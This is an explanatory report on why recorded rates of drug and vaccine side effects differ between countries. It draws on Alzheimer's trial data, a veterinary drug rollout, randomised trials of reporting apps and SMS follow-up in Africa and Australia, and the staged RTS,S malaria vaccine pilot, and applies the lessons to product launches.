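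These figures do not measure which countries detect harm. A health ministry can ban a drug the day after reading that France has banned it, without having received a single report from its own doctors. Another country may have nothing to withdraw because the drug was never sold there. A regulator that knows of a danger may also manage it without withdrawing the drug. Britain withdrew the diabetes drug troglitazone because of deaths from liver damage, while the United States kept it on sale and told doctors to monitor patients' livers more closely.

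That example comes from an earlier study by the same team, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), which looked at 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths. At least 16 remained on sale in some countries after at least two other countries had withdrawn them. By then the deaths were public knowledge, so a lack of local complaints cannot be the main reason those countries kept the drugs. The researchers suggest that the risk may differ between countries, that the drug may be cheaper than the alternatives, and that poorer countries have less capacity to restrict dangerous medicines. Commercial interests may also play a part.

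Governments with access to the same medical journals have made different decisions about the painkiller metamizole. The first recorded death was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries have kept it on sale with warnings.

### The same protocol in every region

A clinical trial removes many of the obstacles to reporting harm. Participants see trial staff at scheduled visits, so they don't need to find a form or a hotline, and every site follows the same protocol. If some regions still record fewer adverse events, the cause must be something other than a missing complaint channel.

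*Comparing recruitment, retention, and safety reporting among geographic regions* (Grill, Raman and colleagues, 2015) pooled four Alzheimer's trials by the drug company Eli Lilly, with 4,694 participants in 31 countries. Two trials tested semagacestat, a pill, and two tested solanezumab, an infusion. The share of participants who had an adverse event begin or get worse after treatment started ranged from 57% in Eastern Europe and Russia to 95% in North America.

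Those two extremes are not a fair comparison, because the 57% comes from a placebo group and the 95% from a group taking semagacestat, which caused more adverse events than placebo. People also stayed in the trials for different lengths of time. The fairest comparison is between people who received the same treatment, using the number of events per person per month:

| Region | Placebo (semagacestat trials) | Semagacestat | Placebo (solanezumab trials) | Solanezumab |
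|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.52 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Western Europe and Israel | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Australia and South Africa | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Asia without Japan | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Eastern Europe and Russia | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| South America and Mexico | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Japan | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

North Americans on placebo had 1.7 to 2.1 times as many recorded events as people in Eastern Europe and Russia, and 2.5 to 3.7 times as many as people in Japan. These gaps are much smaller than the hundredfold difference between Cape Verde and Tanzania. Regular visits and trained staff seem to remove most of the variation between places, though the trials also took place in wealthier countries and at clinics with research experience.

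Japanese patients had 0.57 events a month on semagacestat and 0.14 on placebo, a fourfold difference. But 0.57 was barely more than the rate for North Americans on placebo, so a company that looked only at Japanese patients taking the drug and judged them by North American standards might have thought it harmless in Japan. In every region, the rate on semagacestat was at least about double the placebo rate. A local comparison group can expose harm even where people report little, because equal under-recording in both groups cancels out.

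*Insights into globalization* (Cummings, Atri and colleagues, 2018) pooled three 24-week trials of the Alzheimer's drug idalopirdine, with 2,506 patients in 34 countries. Patients on placebo had an average of 1.01 adverse events in Eastern Europe and Turkey, 1.63 in the United States and Canada, and 1.64 in Western Europe and Israel. At the highest dose, the average was 60% higher than on placebo in the United States and Canada, but only 23% higher in Eastern Europe and Turkey. An observer who saw only the Eastern European data would have had a much weaker warning. Low reporting doesn't fully explain the difference, because the increase was also only about 21% in Western Europe and Israel, where patients on placebo reported about as many events as those in the United States and Canada. Not every trial used the highest dose, so the placebo and highest-dose groups do not match exactly.

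By contrast, Grill and colleagues found no regional differences in serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital stays. In the idalopirdine trials, these events were rare and their rates were similar everywhere. Patients on placebo had 0.08 per patient in Eastern Europe and Turkey, 0.10 in the United States and Canada, and 0.05 in Western Europe and Israel. Trial staff in different regions evidently disagree much more about whether to record a headache than a night in hospital. Outside a trial, where nobody follows up each patient, a hospital stay can easily go unreported as well.

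### Why one region records less

One region may produce fewer reports of harm than another because the product does less harm there, because its users are different, or because doctors and families don't recognise the harm or don't report it. A simple count of reports is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but the trials help.

Nobody in the placebo groups took the drug, so its effects cannot explain the gap in reported problems between those groups, but differences between the patients could. In the Lilly trials, North American participants were on average 75 years old and those from Eastern Europe and Russia 71. Almost half of the North Americans were already taking two other Alzheimer's medicines, compared with 14% in Eastern Europe and Russia and under 1% in Japan. Older people fall ill more often, and the extra medicines have side effects of their own. But participants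 had to have taken a steady dose of those medicines for at least two months, and the count included only problems that began or got worse during the trial, so the extra medicines probably explain only part of the gap.

Patients in Eastern Europe did not have fewer serious events, which suggests that they were not simply healthier and that the missing events were mostly mild ones that nobody mentioned or wrote down. The evidence is not conclusive, because serious events were few and hospitals may admit patients more readily in some countries than in others. Cummings and colleagues think that differences in patients' other illnesses may have contributed.

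Whether trial staff learn of a problem can depend on who accompanies the participant. People with Alzheimer's disease may forget that they felt sick last week, so staff rely heavily on a companion. In the Lilly trials, 70% of North American participants came with a spouse, compared with only 40% in Eastern Europe and Russia. Half of the participants in Eastern Europe and Russia came with an adult child, who may not live with them and could miss a dizzy spell. But in Japan 65% came with a spouse and participants still reported very little, so the choice of companion can't be the whole explanation.

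Some harms can also be detected only with equipment. Duga and colleagues found 204 reports of a disturbance in the heart's electrical rhythm that shows up only on an electrocardiogram. A clinic that can't record electrocardiograms will never report this disturbance, even if its staff are conscientious.

In the semagacestat trials, about 41% of the placebo group in Eastern Europe and Russia dropped out, compared with 24% in North America. Most of the Eastern European dropouts gave their own decision as the reason, and 28% gave an adverse event, compared with 48% of dropouts in North America. Some of the Eastern Europeans may have felt unwell and left without saying so, in which case the trials may have missed some adverse events. Dropouts don't explain the gap in the idalopirdine trials, where 86% to 90% of patients in each region finished.

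### Few reports despite strong institutions

In the Lilly trials, Japan had the lowest rate of recorded adverse events in three of the four groups, even though it has good hospitals, working courts and a free press. It also had the lowest dropout rates, so the participants were still in touch with the staff. They may have mentioned fewer minor complaints, or their doctors may have written fewer down. Grill and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may have affected what caregivers told the staff.

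Japan's national database holds about 0.9 million reports, while the main US database holds 26.3 million, although the United States has less than three times Japan's population. The totals are not strictly comparable because the US database also includes many foreign cases. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that doctors wrote 70.5% of the Japanese reports and consumers 7.4%, while consumers wrote 53.4% of the American ones. They think this may be because Japan's system relies mainly on health professionals. A harm that patients notice and doctors dismiss would probably surface sooner in the United States.

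Recording habits can make deaths appear less common than they are. Dhakal cites research showing that Japanese reports listed death as an adverse event less often than reports from other countries. When the researchers checked the other parts of the form, the rate of fatal outcomes was similar. A company that counted only deaths listed as adverse events would have concluded that its product was safer in Japan.

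#### A dog medicine that reached Europe first

Librela, a monthly injection for dogs with painful arthritis, had something close to a staged regional rollout among rich countries. Its manufacturer, Zoetis, launched it in Britain and the European Union in February 2021, in Canada and Australia in March 2023, and in the United States in September 2023. In *Global pharmacovigilance reporting of the first monoclonal antibody for canine osteoarthritis*, Monteiro, Simon and colleagues (2025) analysed the company's safety reports up to June 2024. Several of them work for Zoetis, which has an interest in how people interpret the reports.

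By March 2023, Zoetis had distributed more than 6 million doses, almost all of them in the early European markets. Reports of ataxia, a loss of coordination in dogs, were below 1 per 10,000 doses. They increased in the three months after the Canadian launch and rose markedly after the American one. Ataxia became the most frequently reported problem in the United States, while the most common complaint in Britain, Germany and Australia was that the drug didn't work well enough. The early markets had plenty of vets, newspapers and lawyers, but produced less warning about ataxia than the later ones.

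The authors suggest that publicity may have encouraged some of the reports. Online discussion of Librela's side effects grew from April 2023, at about the same time as reports first increased. Owners may have gone online because their dogs were ill, or reported an illness because of what they had read there. A *Wall Street Journal* article on the side effects appeared in April 2024, about a year too late to have caused the first increase. The authors accept that the drug might cause ataxia, and Zoetis has updated the label.

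They also point out that the countries had used Librela for different lengths of time, and that reporting often fluctuates soon after a launch. Zoetis calculates its rates by dividing reports by doses sold, which could add to this effect. If a side effect usually appears after the first or second injection, a country where most dogs are new to the drug will have a higher rate per dose than one where most dogs have already had 20 injections, even if the same share of dogs fell ill.

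But timing can't explain all of the differences between countries. Canada and Australia received Librela in the same month, but Canada had the highest overall reporting rate of the eight largest markets and Australia had the fourth highest. Britain and Germany also started together, but Britain's rate was above the global average of 9.5 reports per 10,000 doses and Germany's was below it. Canadians also report more about Zoetis's other products, which suggests a national habit of reporting rather than something peculiar to Librela or Canadian dogs.

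Comparing Librela with Zoetis's other products in each country would account for differences in reporting habits, but it would not show whether the drug causes ataxia. Many old dogs with arthritis become unsteady without the drug, and Monteiro and colleagues note that little data exists on how often dogs of a given age or breed develop such conditions. To find out, vets would have to examine treated and untreated dogs of the same age on the same schedule.

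## Experiments that made reporting easier

When one country sends fewer reports about a drug than another, its patients may really have suffered less harm. An experiment can rule this out by changing only how people report. Researchers take clinics in one country that hand out the same drug over the same months, and give staff at a randomly chosen half an easier way to report. If those clinics then send clearly more reports than the rest, the channel is the reason, and the other clinics must have had similar cases that nobody reported.

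### An app for Ugandan clinics

The largest experiment of this kind took place in Uganda, which began moving HIV patients to a new drug, dolutegravir, in 2018. Nearly 350,000 people were taking it within a year, but the national drug-safety centre received few reports of side effects. *Effectiveness of the Med Safety mobile application* (Kiguba, Mwebaza and colleagues, 2022), the plan for the trial, notes that only 3% of Ugandan health workers had reported a suspected reaction in 2014. The workers blamed a lack of paper forms, a shortage of computers with internet access, and getting no response when they did report. A web form had not helped much. In the first year of dolutegravir, the centre received 92 reports about HIV medicines online and 290 on paper.

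Med Safety is a free phone app for reporting drug reactions. A nurse can fill in a report offline, and the app sends it once the phone is online. Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*, tested it in 367 clinics, 184 of which were given the app. About 80% of the staff owned a smartphone. Pharmacists trained staff in both groups to report on paper and online, and both groups got posters and six months of reminders. Only one group also learned to use the app, so the trial can show what the app adds to training but not what the training itself achieved.

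The researchers counted reports per 100,000 person-months, where one person-month is one patient taking dolutegravir for a month. They estimated the rates and ratios with a statistical model that accounts for differences between clinics.

| Type of reaction | Rate without app | Rate with app | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.9 | 10.6 | 1.73 (1.26 to 2.37) |
| Non-serious | 3.2 | 6.5 | 1.97 (1.51 to 2.59) |
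| Serious | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.22 (0.83 to 1.78) |
| Non-serious, dolutegravir only | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.56 (2.11 to 3.11) |
| Serious, dolutegravir only | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.30 (0.62 to 2.72) |

The app raised reporting by about 73%, and nearly all of the increase was in reports of non-serious reactions. The effect did not depend on the reminders. Clinics with the app sent 2.5 times as many reports as the others in the first six months, and twice as many in the next six, after the reminders had stopped. In the second year they sent 3.4 times as many. The ratio for the whole follow-up is lower than all three, so the advantage may have shrunk in the third year, though the figures cover different sets of clinics.

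#### The clinics that never reported

Only 162 of the 367 clinics filed any reports over a median follow-up of about 38 months. 48% of clinics with the app filed at least one, compared with 40% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The app seems mainly to have increased reporting among clinics that would have reported anyway.

The other 205 clinics had the same drugs and the same basic training. Together, the 367 clinics filed 3,622 reports. If these had been spread evenly across patients, a typical clinic, with about 900 people on dolutegravir, would have filed seven or eight. Its chance of filing none would have been less than one in a thousand, so luck cannot explain why so many clinics filed none.

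#### Reports with the dates missing

More reports are useful only if they show what happened. Two of the researchers checked a random 30% of the serious reports. Most identified a patient, a drug, a reaction and a reporter, the minimum the WHO asks for. But many lacked the date the reaction began, the date the patient started the drug, or the outcome.

High blood sugar made up 40% of the serious reports about dolutegravir, but many people develop it without taking the drug. If a patient's blood sugar was already high before the first pill, dolutegravir did not cause the problem, and reviewers can't tell this from a report without dates. Kiguba and colleagues have not yet published results on whether the app changed how complete reports were.

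Reports can also be incomplete or arrive too late. Thomas, Abiri and colleagues (2022), in *Inconsistent Country-Wide Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions to Antimicrobials in Sierra Leone*, studied 566 reports from 2017 to 2021. In 44% of them, staff filled in less than three-quarters of the required fields. The median time from the first symptoms to the report's entry in the national database was 165 days. A company that waited three months before expanding would have decided before seeing most of those reports.

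### Larger increases from weaker designs

As well as handing out a new form, the Tanzanian programme trained staff at seven large hospitals, sent pharmacists round the wards to look for reactions, and had staff telephone patients after they finished their medicine. Reporting then rose from 2 to 85 reports per million inhabitants in a year. According to *Effectiveness of a structured stimulated spontaneous safety monitoring of medicines reporting program*, the country produced 225 reports in the 18 months before the programme and 16,332 in the 18 months after it began.

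The researchers compared reporting before and after the programme and had no randomly chosen group of hospitals without it, so they could not rule out that other changes at about the same time increased reporting. In 2018, for example, Tanzania adopted dolutegravir as its preferred HIV treatment and issued new regulations on drug safety. The regulator was also running other efforts to encourage reporting.

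They can hardly explain most of the increase, though, because they applied to the whole country and the increase was not nationwide. One hospital, Muhimbili in Dar es Salaam, went from 6 reports to 11,430, while three of the other hospitals in the programme sent seven reports in total in 18 months. Muhimbili's managers put its 208 intern pharmacists on a day and night rota to follow up patients. The other hospitals had between 2 and 20 intern pharmacists. Staff time and managers who wanted the reports probably mattered more than the training, since all seven hospitals received it. Patients and other consumers sent only 29 reports after the programme began, compared with 17 before.

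About 96% of the reports described non-serious reactions, but some of these were useful. Within two weeks, one hospital reported a cluster of patients with itching and swollen faces after injections of vancomycin, an antibiotic. Vancomycin can cause this when it enters the blood too fast, and the remedy was to train staff to give it more slowly.

Kiguba and colleagues describe a small trial in Laos that produced an even more striking ratio than the Ugandan one. One hospital, with 31 participating health workers, got a reporting app, and another, with 34, did not. Over four months, the reporting rate was 10.5 times as high in the hospital with the app (95% interval 3.2 to 54). The analysis treated the workers as independent, but people in one hospital share managers, patients and habits, so the interval, though wide, understates the uncertainty. With only one hospital in each group, no statistical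 adjustment could have separated the effect of the app from other differences between the hospitals, such as an unusually keen head pharmacist.

### Asking people instead of waiting

The Ugandan app still relied on a health worker deciding to report. Other researchers have asked people directly whether anything went wrong after a vaccination. In *Efficacy of m-Health for the detection of adverse events following immunization*, Gold, Lincoln and colleagues (2021) tested this with 6,338 vaccinated adults and parents of vaccinated children in Australia. They texted two-thirds of them 2, 7 and 14 days after the vaccination, and those who replied that there had been a medical problem gave details by phone or online. The researchers verified adverse events for 4.3% of the people they texted. For the remaining third, they searched for ordinary passive reports and found them for 0.3%. Even in a rich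 country with good clinics, passive reporting therefore missed more than nine in ten of the events that texting could find.

Nyambayo, Gold and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy and Feasibility of SMS M-Health for the Detection of Adverse Events*, repeated the experiment at two hospitals near Harare, Zimbabwe. They enrolled 4,560 people and texted a random half of them, asking whether the vaccinated person had felt unwell and sought help from anyone, including a traditional healer. Staff telephoned those who said yes and confirmed 44 adverse events. Eleven of the 44 people had been admitted to hospital, including a day-old baby who died. The other half of the participants produced no passive reports.

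Since the texts were assigned at random, the second half should also have had roughly 44 such events, but none were reported. By the rule of three, passive reporting therefore probably catches no more than about 7% of them. The true share may be lower, because 69% of the people who got the texts never answered, and some of them must also have fallen ill. The researchers think that many of the hospital stays had other causes, such as COVID-19, and nobody could establish why the baby died. But a reporting system is supposed to collect such cases so that experts can judge the cause, and passive reporting alone would have given them no cases to review.

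#### Who answers

Zimbabwe's drug regulator had paid for the text replies in advance, so the price of a text does not explain the poor response there. People with less education and people without jobs answered less often, so the method worked worst for those who probably also have the most trouble complaining. In Australia, only about 10% failed to answer.

Language also caused errors. Staff phoned and reached 121 people who had replied "yes", and 77 of them had not had an adverse event. The researchers suggest that many Shona speakers use "yes" to mean that they are well. The texts were in English, which everyone in the trial had said they understood. Without the follow-up calls, the researchers would have wrongly counted those 77 people as having had adverse events. However, the calls took time. The median delay between seeking medical help and a completed report was 22 days, compared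 with 3 days for phone interviews in Australia.

The best way to reach people varies from place to place. In *Active surveillance of immunization adverse effects*, a trial with 396 participants in southern Ethiopia, 93% of parents responded to phone calls, 78% to diary cards and 71% to texts. In Australia, however, *Comparison of text-messaging to voice telephone interviews for active surveillance* (Regan, Blyth and colleagues, 2015) found that texts got more and faster answers than phone calls.

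Texts are cheap enough to send in the numbers needed to find fairly rare harms. *SMS-Based Active Surveillance of Adverse Events following Immunization in Children* describes an Italian project that sent 254,160 messages to parents. Only 28% answered, but they supplied 21,231 reports, 50 of them serious. Eleven of the serious reports were of seizures with fever after a combined vaccine against measles and three other diseases, about one for every 3,000 doses. The project had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these cases parents or doctors would have reported without the texts.

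### Why serious reports hardly rose in Uganda

Kiguba and colleagues suggest that the app made little difference to reports of serious reactions because health workers tend to report these reactions whatever the method. The figures give this some support. Mild side effects are much more common than serious ones, yet clinics without the app reported as many serious reactions as non-serious ones, so a serious reaction must have been more likely to be reported.

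Making reporting easier can raise the chance that a harm is reported and still leave that chance low. Before the trial, the researchers had estimated that reports about dolutegravir and a tuberculosis drug covered barely 5% of the reactions expected from experience elsewhere. In Zimbabwe, 11 people in one half of the trial went into hospital, and no report came from the other half. In Tanzania, the database held 598 serious reports for the three years. Only 225 reports of any kind came from the 18 months before the programme, so at least 373 of the serious ones must have come afterwards. The programme could not have added so many if staff had already been reporting serious reactions.

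The other explanation is that something besides the form kept serious reactions from being reported. More than half of the Ugandan clinics had no doctor. A nurse can see a rash but needs a test to find high blood sugar. Another 8% of the serious dolutegravir reports concerned erectile dysfunction, which many men would rather not mention to a nurse. An app can't help with either problem. The kind of facility, from a small health centre to a specialised HIV clinic, accounted for 48% of the variation in reporting rates for serious reactions but only 14% for non-serious ones. This fits with some facilities being much better than others at recognising serious reactions, although larger facilities may simply have treated sicker people.

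Fear may also discourage reporting. Zvanaka, Tsitsi and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the adverse events following immunizations surveillance system in Harare City*, interviewed 51 health workers in Harare. All but one knew what the reporting system was for, but 24 complained of getting no feedback and 16 mentioned a fear of victimisation. A nurse who gave the injection has more reason to worry about a report of a child's death than about one of a sore arm. Health workers may also not use a reporting tool even if they like it. In *A Pilot Study of an mHealth Application for Healthcare Workers*, five South African health workers said that a phone app had improved their communication about adverse events, yet they submitted only 9 of the 33 forms the researchers expected.

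The app may also have increased serious reports, with the trial too small to show it. The interval runs from a 17% fall to a 78% rise, so it includes the 73% rise for all reactions together. We can't tell from the trial alone which explanation is right, but the evidence from Zimbabwe and Tanzania makes it hard to believe that serious harms mostly get reported anyway.

### What a report button would change

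If a company adds a "report a problem" button to its app in an early market where people already report serious harms by other routes, the button will mostly bring in small complaints. These help the company fix small faults. A lack of serious reports is somewhat reassuring with or without the button, because people already had ways to report serious harms. The company's main worry will be that staff overlook an urgent message among twice as many trivial ones.

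If people keep quiet about serious harms because they don't recognise them, feel ashamed or fear punishment, the button may mislead the company. Complaints about prices and slow replies will go up, so the channel will appear to work. The company will feel more confident that it would hear about an injury, although the chance of that has barely changed.

How much a button helps also depends on what it replaces. *Improving community based AEFI (Adverse Events Following Immunization) reporting rate* (Tsafack and Ateudjieu, 2015) describes a trial with 471 parents at a hospital in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The researchers told half the parents to come back to the hospital if their child fell ill after a vaccination. The others could ring the researchers and hang up before anyone answered, which costs the caller nothing. The parents who could ring reported 19 events in a month, and the others reported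 one. The 95% interval for the ratio is very wide, from 2.5 to 140, and most of the events were fevers or sore injection sites. The free missed call replaced a trip to the hospital, whereas the Ugandan app replaced a paper or web form, so a company whose users can already complain online should expect a gain closer to Uganda's.

Personal contact may increase reporting more than another report button would. Tsafack and Ateudjieu describe an earlier trial in which researchers randomly assigned 451 Cameroonian health facilities to weekly text reminders, weekly visits from a supervisor, or neither, after a vaccination campaign. The visits raised reporting more than the texts did. The equivalent for a company would be to have local staff regularly visit clinics, schools or consumer groups in the early market, ask what has gone wrong, and tell people what happened to their last report.

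## Staged vaccine and drug introductions that did not rely on complaints

In 2019, Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began giving the first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, to children in some areas while holding it back in others. Health workers there file few reports about side effects, and many of the children who die do so at home. The health ministries, the WHO and the vaccine's maker, GSK, therefore looked for harm themselves, in hospitals, villages and homes. They also kept the ordinary reporting systems and tried to strengthen them, so we can compare what each method found.

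### Three warnings from an earlier trial

The three countries already knew which harms worried people most, because a trial in seven African countries between 2009 and 2014 had produced three safety signals. *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* (Guerra Mendoza, Garric and colleagues, 2019) describes them in detail. The trial enrolled 8,922 children aged 5 to 17 months and 6,537 younger infants. A third of each age group got four doses of RTS,S, a third got three doses and then a different vaccine, and a third got only other vaccines.

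Among the older children, doctors diagnosed 11 cases of meningitis in the first group, 10 in the second and one in the third. Cerebral malaria, which can put a child in a coma, followed a similar pattern, with 19, 24 and 10 cases. The third signal was that, across both age groups, 2.4% of the girls who got RTS,S died, compared with 1.3% of those who did not. Boys showed no such difference.

If RTS,S had no effect on meningitis, about a third of the 22 cases should have been in the group that never received it. The chance of one case or none there is about 1 in 600. But the researchers examined many outcomes in two age groups, and they analysed cerebral malaria and girls' deaths only after seeing the data. Enough comparisons will produce some unlikely imbalances by chance.

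There were other reasons for doubt. The younger infants had no excess of meningitis or cerebral malaria, and 15 of the trial's 40 meningitis cases came from a single site in Malawi. Praet, Asante and colleagues (2022) note in *Assessing the safety, impact and effectiveness of RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* that the group without the vaccine had unexpectedly few cases, with one among about 3,000 children in almost four years. The 22 cases could not settle the question, so the WHO recommended large pilots before any wider use.

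### Choosing the areas by lot

Asante, Mathanga and colleagues (2024) explain in *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* that the main evaluation divided the pilot regions into 158 areas of about 100,000 people each. Half introduced the vaccine in 2019, and the other half served as comparison areas. A statistician helped draw up ways of splitting the areas so that both halves had similar levels of malaria, vaccination rates and numbers of clinics. A community representative in each country then picked one of these splits at random. Any remaining differences between the halves were therefore due to chance, which is rarely true when a company picks the markets for its first launch.

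The planners also based the length of the wait on how much evidence they needed to detect the harms they feared. According to WHO's *Full evidence report on the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine* (2021), they would have a 90% chance of detecting signals as large as those in the trial once they had 90 cases of meningitis, 400 of cerebral malaria, and 2,000 deaths among children of vaccine age. They expected this to take about two years. WHO's advisers had agreed in 2019 that it could recommend the vaccine more widely if the signals did not reappear and the data pointed to a benefit.

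Harm is harder to see in whole areas than in a trial, because some children in the vaccinating areas miss the vaccine and some from the comparison areas travel to get it. The trial's figures imply that RTS,S multiplied the risk of meningitis by 10.5. If that is true, and the vaccine reaches 65% of children in the vaccinating areas and 5% in the comparison areas, the vaccinating areas would have 0.65 × 10.5 + 0.35, or about 7.2, cases for every one expected without the vaccine. The comparison areas would have 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95, or about 1.5. The planners therefore had to look for a ratio between 4 and 5 instead of 10.5.

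### Hospitals, villages and home visits

The evaluators equipped 18 hospitals as sentinel sites, eight in Ghana, six in Kenya and four in Malawi. Staff recorded every admission of a child between one month and five years old, vaccinated or not. The hospitals received training, malaria tests and kits for lumbar punctures, in which a doctor draws fluid from the spine to check for meningitis. Many hospitals in poor areas diagnose meningitis and cerebral malaria from symptoms alone and can easily confuse them. Even the sentinel hospitals performed lumbar punctures on only 62% of the 4,136 children with suspected meningitis. The hospitals found 132 probable or confirmed cases.

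Hospitals can't count children who never reach them. WHO also warns that the sentinel hospitals were better than most and may have served richer, more urban families. To find deaths at home, the evaluators trained village reporters, who went door to door or heard of deaths from local informants. In Malawi, the reporters included literate volunteers from village health committees, according to *Retention and attrition of community health volunteers in rural Malawi*.

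When a reporter learned of a child's death, an interviewer visited the family to confirm the child's age, sex and home, and to ask how the child had died. The network recorded 14,663 deaths in about two years. Families' accounts don't reliably distinguish meningitis from malaria, so the evaluators used them only to exclude deaths from injury. They could then test whether the vaccine changed the total number of deaths and whether it affected girls differently from boys.

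GSK ran its own study in separate parts of the pilot regions. It enrolled about 45,000 children, half of them in areas that offered the vaccine, and planned ten home visits to each child over about four years. Staff also tracked the children's visits to clinics and hospitals. Before the launch, GSK had begun following about 20,000 children to learn how often rare diseases occur without the vaccine. Without such data, a few cases after a launch can look like an outbreak, and Praet and colleagues explain that many countries with malaria have little or none.

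The study followed each child closely but found very few cases of the feared diseases. Haine, Oneko and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*, report results up to a year after the third dose. There was one meningitis case with a confirmed cause among vaccinated children and one among unvaccinated children. The rate ratio was 0.96 (95% interval 0.06 to 15.34), so these cases could not rule out even the tenfold increase seen in the trial. There were three cases of cerebral malaria among vaccinated children and two among unvaccinated children, and the rate ratio was 1.43 (0.24 to 8.58).

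The 18 hospitals found far more cases because they drew on a much larger population, though they also used a broader definition of meningitis. Home visits are better for detecting conditions that an ordinary clinic would not recognise. GSK helped analyse and write up its study, while the funders of the main evaluation had no such role.

### What the reporting systems received

Both sets of researchers, ordinary health workers and the public reported adverse events after vaccination to national regulators. *Safety monitoring of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Ashie, Mandale and colleagues, 2026) gives the totals for 2019 to 2023, when the three countries gave about 6.6 million doses. The table shows the number of reports from each source and, in brackets, the number per 100,000 doses given in that country.

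| Source | Ghana | Kenya | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK's study | 2,196 (85.5) | 491 (27.0) | 178 (8.1) |
| Main evaluation, including sentinel hospitals | 54 (2.1) | 1,102 (60.6) | 0 |
| Routine reporting | 42 (1.6) | 30 (1.6) | 151 (6.9) |
| All sources | 2,292 (89.2) | 1,623 (89.2) | 329 (15.0) |

Ghana and Kenya had the same overall reporting rate, but nearly all of Ghana's reports came from GSK's study, while two-thirds of Kenya's came from hospitals. Malawi's overall rate was a sixth of theirs, although its routine passive reporting produced four times as many reports per dose. Malawi therefore had the strongest passive reporting of the three, but its low total would have suggested the weakest.

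Malawi's count was zero because the evaluation's protocol did not tell the sentinel hospitals there to send adverse-event reports to the regulator, even though they were recording cases for the evaluation. A harm can therefore be carefully recorded in an evaluation's database but missing from the regulator's.

The figures in brackets understate how much more GSK's study found than routine reporting did, because they divide the study's reports by all the doses in each country. *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* (Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 48,000 children a year were born in the study's areas, half of them where the vaccine was available. Even if all 24,000 of those children a year had received all four doses, they would have received at most about 430,000 doses over the whole period. The study's 2,865 reports would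 therefore be at least 660 per 100,000 doses. Routine reporting across the three countries produced 3.4 per 100,000, about one two-hundredth of that rate.

Most of the extra reports probably describe illnesses that the children would have had anyway. But routine reporting missed them even though the countries had trained health workers, distributed forms and set up phone and online channels for the pilot. As in the Ugandan app trial, most health workers did not report even with better tools.

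#### Reports that nobody assessed

The regulators classed 2,149 of the 4,244 reports as serious. Expert committees had assessed whether the vaccine was to blame in only 549 of the serious reports, or 26%. The share assessed was 85% in Ghana, 20% in Malawi and 8% in Kenya. The committees blamed the vaccine in 30 of the 549.

Ashie and colleagues write that none of the reported deaths was due to the vaccine. For Kenya, the committee's work alone isn't enough to support that claim. The hospital reports there included 265 deaths, but the committee assessed only 72 hospital reports of any kind, which left at least 193 of those deaths unassessed. It required a county team to investigate each case first, and the teams lacked money and often heard about cases late. In GSK's study, the researchers judged the causes themselves, outside the committee's process.

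Doctors can rarely tell, even from complete records, whether a vaccine given months earlier caused a child's meningitis. The main safety conclusion therefore had to come from comparing how often children fell ill in different areas, which did not require judging the cause of any individual case.

### How routine reports could create a false alarm

Schellenberg and colleagues argue that routine reports could not test any of the three signals. In the trial, meningitis and cerebral malaria occurred throughout the four years of follow-up and did not cluster soon after vaccination. A doctor who sees a child with meningitis eight months after an injection is unlikely to connect the two and report the case. Routine reporting works better for reactions that come on soon after the injection, such as a severe allergic reaction.

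No parent or nurse could notice a higher death rate among vaccinated girls from a single death. Detecting it requires counting deaths among both girls and boys, with and without the vaccine.

Routine reports could also have made a harmless vaccine look dangerous. Children in the vaccinating areas received RTS,S mostly at ages when the ordinary schedule includes no other vaccine. If a child there fell ill within a few days, a nurse might report it as a possible reaction. A nurse in a comparison area would have no reason to report the same illness in a child of the same age, because that child would not have been vaccinated recently.

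Suppose 60 children of vaccine age get meningitis in each half of the pilot. In the vaccinating half, 20 of them fall ill within a month of a dose, and nurses report 10 of those cases. Nurses in the other half report none. The regulator sees 10 cases against zero, although the vaccine has done no harm. Schellenberg and colleagues worried that such a comparison could lead a country to withdraw a vaccine that saves lives.

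After an AI product launches, people may likewise start blaming it for scams that were already common, while victims in a country without the product blame the scammer.

### What the comparison areas showed

Asante and colleagues avoided this problem by counting illnesses and deaths in both sets of areas, whatever their suspected cause. They also used children who were too young or too old for the vaccine as a comparison group within each area. In the vaccinating areas, 28 children with meningitis were of vaccine age and 44 were not, a ratio of 0.64. In the comparison areas, the numbers were 25 and 35, a ratio of 0.71. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.89.

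As in the Alzheimer's trials, under-recording cancels out if it is equal in both groups. This matters where access to hospital varies from place to place. The researchers calculated a result for each country and combined them, giving more weight to the more precise ones, which lowered the estimate from 0.89 to 0.63.

The table compares their results up to April 2021 with the ratios expected if the trial's signals had been real. A ratio of 1 means the vaccine made no difference.

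| Outcome in children of vaccine age | Cases, vaccinating and comparison areas | Ratio (95% interval) | Ratio if the signal were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 28 and 25 | 0.63 (0.22 to 1.79) | 4 to 5 |
| Cerebral malaria | 52 and 56 | 1.03 (0.61 to 1.74) | about 1.6 |
| Deaths of girls | 1,220 and 1,265 | 0.95 (0.85 to 1.07) | 1.4 to 1.6 |

The result for girls is the clearest because it rests on more than two thousand deaths. The researchers also compared the vaccine's effect on girls with its effect on boys and found a relative mortality ratio of 1.03 (0.88 to 1.21), where a figure above 1 would mean that girls fared worse. The data are therefore compatible with a modest disadvantage for girls of up to about 21%, but the trial's signal was much larger.

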